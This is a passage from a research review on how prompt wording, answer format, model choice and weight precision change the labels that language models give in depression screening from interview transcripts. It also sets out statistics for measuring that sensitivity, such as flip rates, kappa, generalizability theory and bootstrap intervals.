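Lin also applied corrections based on the 189 older interviews, unchanged, to the 86 newer ones, in which software controlled Ellie and produced the transcripts. Subtracting the old offsets overcorrected, reducing the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, although 34% of the participants were positive on the questionnaire. The cut-offs chosen by matching the number flagged did better, flagging 37% with a median sensitivity of 72%. The configuration that was most accurate on the older interviews used Qwen2.5 14B. With its old cut-off, it flagged 43% and had a sensitivity of 83%.

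That result comes from a single move between two closely related sets of interviews, and a move to a different clinic could go worse. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* used language models to predict a positive depression screen from students' answers to other questionnaires. Lowering GPT's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.38, based on one cohort of students, slightly reduced the average of its F1 scores for positive and negative students in another cohort, from 0.732 to 0.702. The failure was larger for image-safety models in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) set cut-offs to wrongly flag 5% of safe images, but on a second dataset the rate was between 16% and 20%.

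A cut-off can stop working when the prompt changes, even if the people stay the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers a question only when the model is confident enough, with a threshold meant to keep the risk of error below 10%. The risk was 7.8% with formal phrasing but 20.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A new threshold for the reasoning prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions. A clinic that adds a request for reasoning to its screening prompt should likewise expect to need a new cut-off, and new questionnaires to set it.

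### Setting contested cases aside

If configurations disagree about someone, a clinic could send that person to a clinician instead of choosing a label. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) recommends a version of this for medical prediction generally, combining several models and giving no answer when they conflict. In Lin's study, requiring 80% agreement raised the majority label's accuracy from 78% to 86%.

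Most of the gain in accuracy came from excluding people who were hard to classify. A single recalibrated configuration was 75% accurate on everyone and 83% accurate without the contested cases. Taking the majority label added only three percentage points to each figure. Excluding a single configuration's own closest calls worked nearly as well, with 82% accuracy on the same number of people, but sensitivity was 48%, compared with 56% for the majority label.

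Whether deferral helps depends on what happens to the people set aside. The published rates can be turned into approximate counts for the 149 test participants, 45 of whom were positive on the questionnaire:

| | Label everyone | Set contested cases aside |
|---|---|---|
| Positive people flagged | 26 | 13 |
| Positive people missed | 19 | 11 |
| Positive people set aside | 0 | 21 |
| Negative people flagged | 12 | 4 |
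| Negative people set aside | 0 | 22 |

If a clinician assesses all 43 people set aside and recognises the 21 positives, the number of positive people missed falls from 19 to 11, and false positives also fall. If nobody has time to assess them, the system finds only 13 of the 45 positive people, half as many as before. Even with the clinician's assessment, 11 positive people are missed, because at least 80% of the configurations agreed about them and they were not set aside.

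A stricter rule requiring 90% agreement raised accuracy further, to 90%, but only 13 of the 45 positive people then received a label.

Disagreement between prompts may not be the best way to choose whom to set aside. Weng and colleagues compared three signals for dropping uncertain images, using 15 rewordings of the same prompt. The closeness of the average score to 50% worked best in 11 of 14 comparisons, and the spread of scores across rewordings worked best in only two. With a cutoff of 50%, a person whose scores range from 60% to 95% gets the same label from every prompt, while someone whose scores all fall between 48% and 52% could get either label.

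## How the effect of a prompt depends on the model

The same change of prompt can raise one model's scores and lower another's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching the answer format from digits to letters raises model A's average PHQ-8 total from 8 to 11 and lowers model B's from 12 to 9. A team that tested only model A would conclude that more people are flagged when answers are letters, and a clinic running model B would find the opposite. A study that averaged the two models' scores would report no effect. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another.

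Across Lin's 11 models, the effect of answer format depended strongly on the model. Nearly three-quarters of the variance that format added to summed symptom scores came from differences in how it affected each model, and only about a quarter came from shifts that all the models shared. Summed ratings were higher than a single direct total in only eight of the 11 models, so the effect of choosing between them also varied by model.

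The rule to rate undiscussed symptoms as absent shifted scores in the same direction in almost every model, probably because the instruction implies which way they should move. The order of the answer letters gives no such cue, so its effect depends on each model's own tendencies.

Models can give different labels even when they all get the same prompt. When Lin used one fixed prompt and scoring rule for all 11 models, two randomly chosen models disagreed on 32% of people at the cut-off of 10, and on 25% when each model selected the same number of people. Some of these models were little better than chance, so two good models might agree more often.

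### Larger models

A stronger model's labels may change less with the prompt, because a model that interprets an interview more accurately may give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, leaving fewer labels near the switching point. But some interviews are ambiguous, and a good model might correctly give probabilities close to 50% for them.

In Lin's study, larger models generally ranked people better. The rank correlation between a model's size and its median AUC was 0.82, where 1 would mean that every larger model beat every smaller one. Most of the gain came at the low end of the size range. The five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters had median AUCs from 0.59 to 0.74, while five of the six larger ones scored between 0.80 and 0.85. The largest, gpt-oss-20b, did no better than Qwen2.5 7B, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of size above 8 billion parameters.

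Larger models also gave more consistent labels, but the labels still depended heavily on the configuration. The table shows the smallest Qwen model and the three largest models in the study, each with 80 configurations.

| Model | Parameters | Median AUC | Median share flagged | Lowest to highest share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.59 | 50% | 0–100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.84 | 24% | 0–68% |
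| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.8 billion | 0.85 | 33% | 1–82% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 0.81 | 14% | 0–46% |

The last column shows the extremes, which result from the whole configuration, not just the wording. Typically, two randomly chosen configurations of the most accurate model gave different labels to 24% of people, or 26% in the newer interviews. The narrower range for gpt-oss-20b is not clearly a strength. Its median sensitivity was only 31%, and a model that flags few people has less room to vary.

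Lin concludes that size improved ranking but not calibration, meaning how closely the scores match the questionnaire's. But the published offsets look better for the larger models. The three largest had median offsets between −0.8 and +0.7 points, while the eight smaller ones overestimated by 3.2 to 7.3 points. A developer who picks one of the larger models may therefore start closer to the right number of positive labels, but some formats could still change that number a lot.

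Another result from the same study partly supports the idea that better models vary less. Configurations whose scores agreed more closely across the five wordings tended to have a higher AUC, with a correlation of 0.71. But Lin measured agreement by correlating the scores, and neither that correlation nor the AUC changes when a wording shifts everyone's score by the same amount.

Evidence from outside medicine is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that prompt sensitivity fell systematically as models got larger within a series, and that it was lower in models trained to follow instructions than in their base models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which tested questions about images, found no consistent benefit from size. Across prompt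 formats, the deviation in accuracy fell from 7.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 2.6 in the 32B version, but rose from 3.9 points in a smaller Gemma 3 model to 5.9 in the 27B version. Models in the GPT-5.2 family also varied substantially.

In a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), the 70B chat version of Llama 2 performed better on average than the 7B version, but its performance varied slightly more across prompts. Sadrieh also tested four models and found that a single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The wording that works best for a model on average may therefore work poorly for some of the people it screens.

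Models of almost the same size can differ widely too. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) altered the prompts for three sets of health questions. One kind of alteration changed between 5% and 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, depending on the task, and between 15% and 38% of Mistral 7B's. About 19.5% of answers changed for both GPT-4.1 Nano and Qwen2.5 7B, but accuracy fell by 8 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 6 for Qwen, because more of the GPT-4.1 Nano answers that changed had been correct.

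### The same model at lower precision

A model's name and size don't fully specify it. Developers often store a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. Lin compared the original version of Qwen2.5 7B with a compressed version. The original had 16-bit weights and ran in a software library called Transformers, while the compressed version had weights of about 4 bits and ran in another library, llama.cpp. A median of 21% of labels changed between the two versions, three times the figure for the psychiatrist wording, and 35% changed in the worst configuration.

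The two runs of the 7B model differed in both precision and software, so the 21% of labels that changed can't be attributed to compression alone. This also makes model sizes harder to compare. Moving up one size within the Qwen2.5 family changed 21% to 25% of labels, about as many as changing the precision and software of the 7B model. The step from 7B to 14B also included that same change in precision and software. Moving from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B changed 73% of labels, far more than a change of software would explain. The smaller Llama typically flagged 97% of people and the larger one 24%.

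Alkaeed and colleagues tested the effect of precision more cleanly, running eight medical and general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at both 16 bits and 4 bits. They measured the share of answers to medical questions that changed when the questions were reworded. Compressing the models to 4 bits raised the average share from 9% to 11% on one set of questions and from 11% to 13% on the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 3% to 7% on the first set. Before replacing the full model with a compressed one, a clinic would need to know how many answers change when only the precision does, which these figures don't measure.

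### Leading models in psychiatry

Lin's results come from open models with at most 21 billion parameters that answered without written reasoning. Leading commercial models are far more capable and normally reason before answering. Lin expects that the effects may be smaller in larger models but warns against assuming they would disappear.

Other psychiatric studies have used stronger models, but they don't fill the gap. *clickBrick prompt engineering* tests Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120b, both well above Lin's limit. It starts with a plain question, "Does the patient show symptoms of depression?", then adds a psychiatrist role, a definition of depression, labelled examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning. This separates the parts of an expert prompt well, but the study compares the prompts by accuracy and related measures, not by how many labels change. Its printed examples are also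 one-line clinical observations, such as "The patient displays elevated mood", which are much easier to judge than an interview.

In their 2026 study of interviews, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini with only one task prompt per condition in the main evaluation, so those results don't show whether it is steadier than other models when the prompt changes. Under the same prompt, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini had nearly the same accuracy for depression (85% and 86%), but GPT-5 Mini was more accurate at identifying whether someone had any disorder at all (65% versus 57%).

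Ali and colleagues' comparison of three yes/no prompts included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025. The gap between that model's best and worst prompts was about the same as for the typical model in the study, although gaps this small could be due to chance.

Written reasoning may not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues worked with a reasoning model, o3-mini, and still warned about small changes of wording, though they gave no figures.

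None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model on the same screening interviews with several equivalent instructions and counted how many people's labels changed. They therefore don't show whether rewording the instruction would change 2% of such a model's labels or 20%. The closest evidence on leading models comes from other areas of medicine, where a study may reword either the instruction or the patient's account.

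### Medical studies that reword the instruction

The best test of recent models is by Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*. They gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal, with written reports, and asked whether each case was abnormal. They presented this task in four prompts, written as a plain question, a set of steps for an assistant, a formal request for a radiology check, and a checklist.

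The table shows how well each model's answers agreed across the four prompts, measured by Fleiss' kappa. The first column comes from an experiment on conflicts between the X-ray and the text, and the second from one that added irrelevant reports of earlier examinations.

| Model | Conflict experiment | Irrelevant reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.80 | 0.79 |
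| MedGemma 4B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 0.05 | 0.24 |

For a yes/no question, a kappa of 0.95 means switching between two prompts changes the model's answer in at most 2.5% of cases on average, and a kappa of 0.75 means at most 12.5%. GPT-5 may be slightly more consistent across prompts than its figures indicate, because it ran at its default temperature, so some of the disagreement could be sampling noise.

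These results mostly support the view that stronger models vary less, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were far more consistent than most of the small models. The exception is Qwen2-VL, which has only 7 billion parameters but had the highest agreement in the conflict experiment. It did no better than chance when given only the X-ray, so its high agreement doesn't reflect skill at reading images.

The task was also easier in one way than screening for depression, because the reports often contained the information GPT-5 needed. It was 83% accurate with or without the X-ray. It is rarely as clear from an interview whether someone would reach the cut-off on a questionnaire, so more cases may be borderline.

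*Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* found much larger effects in three commercial models that looked for tubes and catheters on chest X-rays. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o found 24% to 85% of nasal feeding tubes, Claude found 54% to 73%, and Gemini found 47% to 59%. Testing only Gemini would therefore badly underestimate how much the prompt matters for GPT-4o.

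The best prompt also depended on the device. GPT-4o's sensitivity for breathing tubes was lowest with a minimal prompt, at 32%, compared with 80% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the minimal prompt raised its sensitivity for Swan–Ganz catheters, which measure pressures in and near the heart, from 40% to 60%, and Gemini's from 20% to 70%. Some of these prompts request reasoning, so they differ in meaning as well as wording. The study shows that commercial models can be very sensitive to a change of instructions, which is consistent with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro staying steady when the meaning stayed the same.

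The kind of rewording can matter more than the model. In the X-ray tests by Sadanandan and Behzadan, swapping words flipped 6% to 8% of answers. Switching between asking whether a finding was present and whether it was absent flipped 25% to 35%, even though the meaning stayed the same. This gap was larger than the gap between most of their models, and both general-purpose and medical models were affected. A screening prompt that asks whether someone is "free of depression" could be riskier than one that swaps "signs" for "symptoms".

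A model can also be accurate but change its answers when the wording changes. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a medical image model that was 78.7% accurate, although rewording flipped 74% of its predictions. Extra training aimed at the problem reduced the flips to 13% without requiring a bigger model. This is evidence against treating accuracy or size as a guarantee of consistent answers.

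*Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* gave one model 80 invented cases, each in three versions worded as if a patient, a general physician or an orthopaedic specialist were asking. Two surgeons scored the 240 replies without knowing which prompt had produced them. The patient version had the highest rate of safety-critical errors, particularly failures to recognise urgent cases. The urgency of a case doesn't depend on who is asking, though a patient may need a simpler explanation than a surgeon. Because the study tested only one model, it can't show whether a stronger one would make fewer of these errors.

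### Medical studies that reword the patient's account

Rewording the case, unlike rewording the instruction, tests whether a model's label stays the same when the same symptoms are described differently. A screening service can keep its instruction constant, but it can't control how patients describe their symptoms.

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They reworded 200 medical exam questions in ten ways each, for example by replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, and kept the 1,761 versions that passed their checks. The rewording changed 7% to 17% of a model's answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms tended to change the most answers, while expanding or shortening abbreviations changed fewer.

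Model size made little difference in this range. The ten models with 7 or 8 billion parameters changed only about one percentage point fewer answers, on average, than the six smaller ones. Medical training didn't reliably help either. The physician-checked rewrites by Gourabathina and colleagues also suggest that size isn't decisive, because they hurt DeepSeek-R1-32B's performance far more than that of the similarly sized MedGemma 27B.

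Commercial models look steadier in *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (Subedi, 2025). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each diagnosed 52 invented cases in four versions, three times per version. The versions differed in wording and in details such as age or country that were not meant to affect the diagnosis. Both models gave equivalent diagnoses every time. But the cases included examination findings and relevant test results, which would often settle the diagnosis regardless of how the patient described the symptoms, whereas a PHQ-8 total has no such test to support it.

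Translation changes every word of a case, so it is a demanding test of whether rewording affects a model. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared six models on English and Polish versions of the same cases. GPT-5 performed about equally well in both languages, while several other models did meaningfully better in English. This fits the idea that stronger models vary less, but Bielik, a model developed for Polish, also performed about equally well in both. A model with similar average scores in the two languages could still give different answers to individual cases.

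Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were perfectly consistent in Subedi's first test. When the account included irrelevant details, such as a hobby of collecting teacups, GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in three of ten cases and Gemini in four. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the changes, given how consistent both models had been.

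Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant details. When Restrepo and colleagues added as many as five irrelevant reports, such as one about a knee X-ray, fewer than 3% of GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers became wrong, compared with up to 21% for Janus-Pro. But a separate report about a knee is easier to recognize as irrelevant than a remark in a screening interview. A remark about a hobby, for example, may be small talk or the only evidence that the person still enjoys anything.

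## Statistics for prompt sensitivity

The same labels can look stable or unstable depending on which statistic a study reports. In this invented example, a model labels 100 people with wording A and again with wording B.

| | B positive | B negative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| A negative | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Thirty of the 100 people are positive on the questionnaire. Wording A flags 24 of them and 16 others, and wording B flags 29 of them and 21 others.

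### Comparing two prompts

Many studies report only the range of accuracy, which is the highest accuracy over all prompts minus the lowest. Here the range is zero because both wordings have an accuracy of 78%. Wording A gives 24 correct positive labels and 54 correct negative ones, while wording B gives 29 and 49. B's five extra correct positive labels offset its five extra false positives, so the range doesn't show the change. Calculating it also requires questionnaire results.

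The range of the share flagged, 50% − 40% = 10 percentage points, doesn't require them. A clinic can use it to estimate how much its follow-up work would grow, but not to determine whether both wordings flag the same people. Both ranges also tend to be larger in studies that try more prompts, even for the same model. If the shares flagged by different prompts follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 2.5 standard deviations with six prompts and 3.7 with 20. The standard deviation across prompts avoids this problem.

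The flip rate is (5 + 15)/100 = 20%. It counts every changed label, regardless of which label is right. By the identity given earlier, 10 of those 20 percentage points come from flagging more people and 10 from flagging different people.

Studies that compare more than two prompts define a flip in different ways. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) calculate two measures for each case: the share of paraphrases that change the original label, and whether any paraphrase changes it. Adding paraphrases can raise the second measure but never lower it. Among Lin's configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random gave conflicting labels to 40% of people on average, while ten chosen at random gave at least one conflicting label to 94%.

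Cohen's kappa compares agreement with the level expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, both wordings would flag 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of people and both would clear 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly everyone gets the same label. If two wordings each flag 95 of 100 people and disagree about ten, they agree on 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Subasic and colleagues found a milder version of this in their grading tasks. Reworded prompts produced identical judgements more often on yes/no tasks than on graded scales (32% vs. 14%), but Fleiss' kappa was lower on the yes/no tasks (0.21 vs. 0.28). Because kappa depends on how common positive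 labels are, a value from a student service isn't directly comparable with one from a psychiatric ward.

McNemar's test checks whether one wording flags more people than the other, beyond what chance would explain. It uses only the 20 changed labels. If the two wordings flagged equally many people in the long run, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would be 4%. B therefore probably flags more people. A test that treated the 40% and the 50% as results from two separate groups would give a probability of about 16% and fail to detect the difference.

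If 10 labels had changed in each direction, McNemar's test would have found no significant difference, even though 20 labels had changed. A non-significant result is therefore not evidence that the labels are stable. Comparing six prompts also means testing 15 pairs, so at least one false positive is quite likely at the usual 5% threshold.

### Comparing many prompts

The earlier formula for the chance that two configurations disagree about a person was approximate. For a set of K configurations, Lin's exact version is:

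2π(1 − π) × K/(K − 1)

Here π is the share of configurations that flag the person. If two of six prompts flag someone, π is 1/3 and the formula gives 0.53. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because 8 of the 15 pairs contain one prompt that flags the person and one that doesn't. The factor K/(K − 1) is needed because the same configuration can't be drawn twice. It adds 20% with six prompts and almost nothing with 880. With only two prompts, the formula's average over people is the flip rate.

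Average disagreement can be low even when rare conflicts affect many participants. In Lin's strictest set of 75 configurations, average disagreement was only 12%, but 53% of participants got each label from at least one configuration.

Most measures of prompt sensitivity in general research on language models are based on accuracy, so they need true labels. FormatSpread, a 2024 method that Sadrieh reviews, varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. In the same year, Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks and found that the models' rank order changed. They called for evaluation with multiple prompts and proposed reporting the best accuracy over a set of prompts, the average accuracy, and a combined score. The average is more realistic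 than the best for a clinic that can't tell in advance which prompt will work best.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a measure that doesn't. They call it sensitivity, but "entropy score" avoids confusion with clinical sensitivity. For each person, it averages the model's predictions over many rewordings and calculates how evenly they are spread over the C possible labels:

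entropy score = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> ln p<sub>c</sub> / ln C

Here p<sub>c</sub> is the average probability of label c. The score is 0 if every wording gives the same label and 1 if the labels split evenly. Someone flagged by two of six prompts scores 0.92. The score rises steeply at first. If one prompt out of 30 gives a different label, the score is 0.21, although two randomly chosen prompts would give different labels only 7% of the time.

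Using the model's probabilities instead of its labels can make the score misleading. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 50% with every wording scores 1, even though rewording has no effect on it. Errica and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which largely avoids this by putting nearly all the probability on one label.

Their second measure, consistency, compares two people who have the same true label:

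consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p<sub>c</sub>(first person) − p<sub>c</sub>(second person)|

If five of six prompts flag one questionnaire-positive person and two of six flag another, the consistency is 0.5. High consistency combined with a high entropy score suggests that rewording causes the same mistakes for everyone, so a better prompt might help. Low consistency points to a problem with the model. In screening, though, people with PHQ-8 totals of 11 and 22 both count as positive, and prompts could easily disagree more about the person who scored 11.

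A low entropy score does not guarantee good labels. On one three-way classification task, Errica and colleagues gave the model Mixtral one worked example per class. Its entropy score fell from 0.203 to 0.017, but its F1 score also fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.652.

PromptSensiScore, from *ProSA* (2024), averages the difference in performance over all pairs of prompts for each question, and then over all questions. Liu and Chu calculate it by scoring right answers as 1 and wrong answers as 0. In a yes/no screen, two prompts' scores differ exactly when their labels differ, so PromptSensiScore equals the average of Lin's formula over people and can be calculated without true labels. With four possible labels, true labels are needed because two different wrong answers count as no difference.

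### Separating people from prompts

None of these statistics measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the people, the model or the wording. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and human raters, estimates each share. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats the writers as the "object of measurement" and the tasks and raters as "facets", meaning conditions that could have been different. In screening, the object of measurement is the person interviewed, and the facets include the model, the wording and the answer format.

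Suppose two people score 6 and 12 with one wording. If another wording gives them 9 and 15, both scores rise by 3 points, which is a main effect of wording. If it gives them 12 and 6 instead, the average is the same but the two people swap places, which is an interaction between person and wording (person × wording). The theory models each score as the overall average plus a main effect for each choice and an interaction for each combination, then estimates the variance of every term.

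Lin did this for 330 configurations that summed eight probability-weighted symptom ratings. The last column converts each share into a standard deviation in PHQ-8 points.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% | 2.6 |
| Model × format | 15.8% | 1.9 |
| Person | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Person × model | 8.1% | 1.4 |
| Wording | 7.7% | 1.3 |
| Format | 5.9% | 1.2 |
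| Model × wording | 4.2% | 1.0 |
| Person × wording | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| All other terms | about 17% | |

The choice of model explained almost three times as much variance as stable differences between people. Changing the wording mostly shifted everyone's scores together, since its main effect was over 20 times as large as its interaction with the person. Much of that main effect probably comes from the rule to rate undiscussed symptoms as absent, so pure paraphrases might well have a smaller effect.

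The 0.3% is slightly too low as a measure of how much wording affects individuals, because it includes only effects that all the models share. Within one model, with the format and transcript view fixed, all the terms that involve wording add up to 15.8% of the variance for shifts common to everyone and 5.0% for shifts specific to a person (including some unexplained variation). So about three-quarters of this variance still comes from shifts common to everyone, most of which a new cut-off could undo.

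Sadrieh's results seem to contradict this. In tests of four models on other tasks, the interaction between prompt and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example. But Sadrieh measured correctness, which can turn a shift in one direction into an interaction. Suppose a model given a new wording flags 20 more people, ten who are positive on the questionnaire and ten who are negative. Ten labels become right and ten become wrong, so average accuracy stays the same. The change in correctness is then entirely interaction, although all 20 labels changed in the same direction. The tasks and models also differ, so this may not explain the whole gap. A screening study can avoid the problem by analysing scores or labels instead of correctness.

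### What averaging over prompts can fix

Dependability is the share of variance in a score that comes from stable differences between people:

dependability = person variance / (person variance + error variance)

For a single configuration, all variance except the person variance counts as error. In Lin's data, the person variance is 2.44 and the total is 23.12, so dependability is 2.44/23.12 = 0.11. Averaging over several wordings divides the wording variance by the number of wordings, and likewise for formats and models. The generalizability coefficient counts only errors that involve the person, so it describes how consistently scores would rank people. The table gives both coefficients, with the two transcript views averaged.

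| Models averaged | Wordings | Formats | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 5 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Averaging one model's results over 15 prompts barely raises dependability because the model variance (6.94) and the person × model variance (1.87) stay in the error. Even with unlimited wordings and formats, dependability with one model could not exceed 2.44/(2.44 + 6.94 + 1.87) = 0.22.

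These figures reflect a strict standard, that a person should get the same score from a different model. A clinic that has settled on one model may only want to know whether another prompt would give the same score. In that case, the model's average offset is a constant, and its tendency to score certain people higher or lower counts as part of what it measures. The same calculation then gives a dependability of about 0.27 for one prompt and 0.57 for the average of 15. Averaging over prompts is much more useful here, but the higher figure also counts consistent errors as dependability, such as always scoring talkative people too high.

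Dependability also varies with who takes part. If almost everyone in a group has few symptoms, person variance is lower, so the same configuration would have lower dependability.

### How certain the numbers are

A flip rate from 100 people is an estimate, and researchers can use a bootstrap to see how much it depends on who took part. A program draws 100 people at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the flip rate. It repeats this, say, 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval. For a flip rate of 20%, the interval would run from about 12% to 28%. Each person's labels have to stay together in every draw, because 30 labels from one interview are not 30 independent observations.

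Lin's bootstrap gave an interval of 39% to 42% for the 40% average disagreement. The bootstrap held the configurations fixed, so the interval shows how the figure might change with other participants but not with other prompts.

To generalise to prompts that nobody has tested, a study has to treat its prompts as a sample too. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of an average. For one model at one temperature, it comes down to

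variance = P/N + W/V + I/(NV) + E/(NVR)

where N is the number of people, V the number of prompts and R the number of repeats. P, W and I are the variances for person, wording and their interaction, and E is the variance between identical runs. Only V reduces the second term, so adding people can't make up for using one prompt. Messing's tests on pairs of chatbot replies show the consequence. Intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and judging model should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but with 2,000 pairs they did so only 78% of the time.

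The formula assumes that all the prompts set the same task. In Messing's test on multiple-choice questions, prompt terms explained 2.7% of the variance across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%, so Messing excluded that prompt. Lin's five wordings don't meet the assumption either, because three of them change the assessment policy. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) departs further from it by treating a basic prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt with added reference material as three draws from all commonly used strategies, although three draws give little information about such a varied collection.

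An estimate of the prompt's effect must also exclude variation between identical runs. A study that runs each prompt once can give only an upper limit for that effect, as *Brittlebench* (2026) acknowledges. Repeating a single prompt measures only the variation between runs. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) lists this as a common substitute for testing several phrasings, which is necessary to measure the prompt's effect.

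### A plan for 100 transcripts

Suppose a team has 100 transcripts and six prompts that clinicians have judged equivalent. Running each prompt five times on each transcript produces 3,000 yes/no judgements, which the team can analyse in four steps.

1. For each person and prompt, calculate how often two of the five runs disagree. The average over all people and prompts is the run-to-run noise.
2. For each person and pair of prompts, compare every run of one prompt with every run of the other, which gives 25 comparisons. The average is the disagreement between prompts.
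3. Subtract the first average from the second.
4. Bootstrap the 100 people to get an interval for the difference.

Suppose prompt A flags a person in four of five runs and prompt B flags the same person in one of five. Within each prompt, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs disagree, so the noise is 40%. Between the prompts, 17 of the 25 comparisons disagree, or 68%, which exceeds the noise by 28 percentage points. Squaring the difference between the two observed rates would instead give (0.8 − 0.2)² = 36%. That method overestimates on average because chance variation in five runs tends to widen the gap between the observed rates.

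Suppose that, across everyone screened, labels differ 6% of the time when the same prompt is rerun and 14% of the time between prompts. A team that ran each prompt once would report 14%, though only 8 percentage points come from the prompts.

The team also needs the share that each prompt flags. If the six shares are 31%, 34%, 36%, 38%, 40% and 49%, the mean is 38% and the standard deviation is 6.2 points. The next table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the share flagged.

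| Design | Counting only the choice of people | Counting people and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, one prompt | ±10 points | ±15 points |
| 100 people, six prompts | at most ±10 points | ±11 points |
| 10,000 people, one prompt | ±1 point | ±12 points |

The last row shows that a very large study can look precise even when most of its uncertainty comes from using a single prompt. The right-hand column still slightly understates the uncertainty, because six prompts give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between prompts. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 points.

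Five repeats may be more than the team needs. In Messing's multiple-choice test, running one prompt three times per question gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that used its runs on more questions first and then on more prompts. The team could start with five repeats on 20 transcripts to see how often identical runs disagree. If they rarely do, two repeats of 15 prompts would still use 3,000 judgements and would better estimate how much labels vary between prompts.

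### Consistency and validity

Studies sometimes defend a set of ratings by showing that they are internally consistent, meaning that people who score high on one symptom also score high on the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* symptoms, it is

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the symptoms' variances / variance of the total)

If eight symptom ratings each have a variance of 0.5 and their total has a variance of 16, Cronbach's alpha is 8/7 × (1 − 4/16) = 0.86, which most researchers would call good.

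The median alpha in Lin's study was 0.91, but across configurations alpha was almost uncorrelated with AUC (0.02 in the original interviews and −0.06 in the newer ones). A model may rate all eight symptoms from one overall impression of a person, which produces a high alpha whether the impression is right or wrong. Among configurations of the same model, the median correlation was higher, at 0.51 in the original interviews and 0.34 in the newer ones. Alpha may therefore help a developer compare formats for one model, but it can't show which model to trust.

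Zhu shows the same problem with a different task. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. The yes/no version of alpha was 0.522 for those verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a reader could not have used alpha to tell the model's verdicts from error-free ones. In simulations with the same error rate, alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. One model with one prompt provides no variation between raters, so no statistic calculated from its verdicts alone can isolate its errors.

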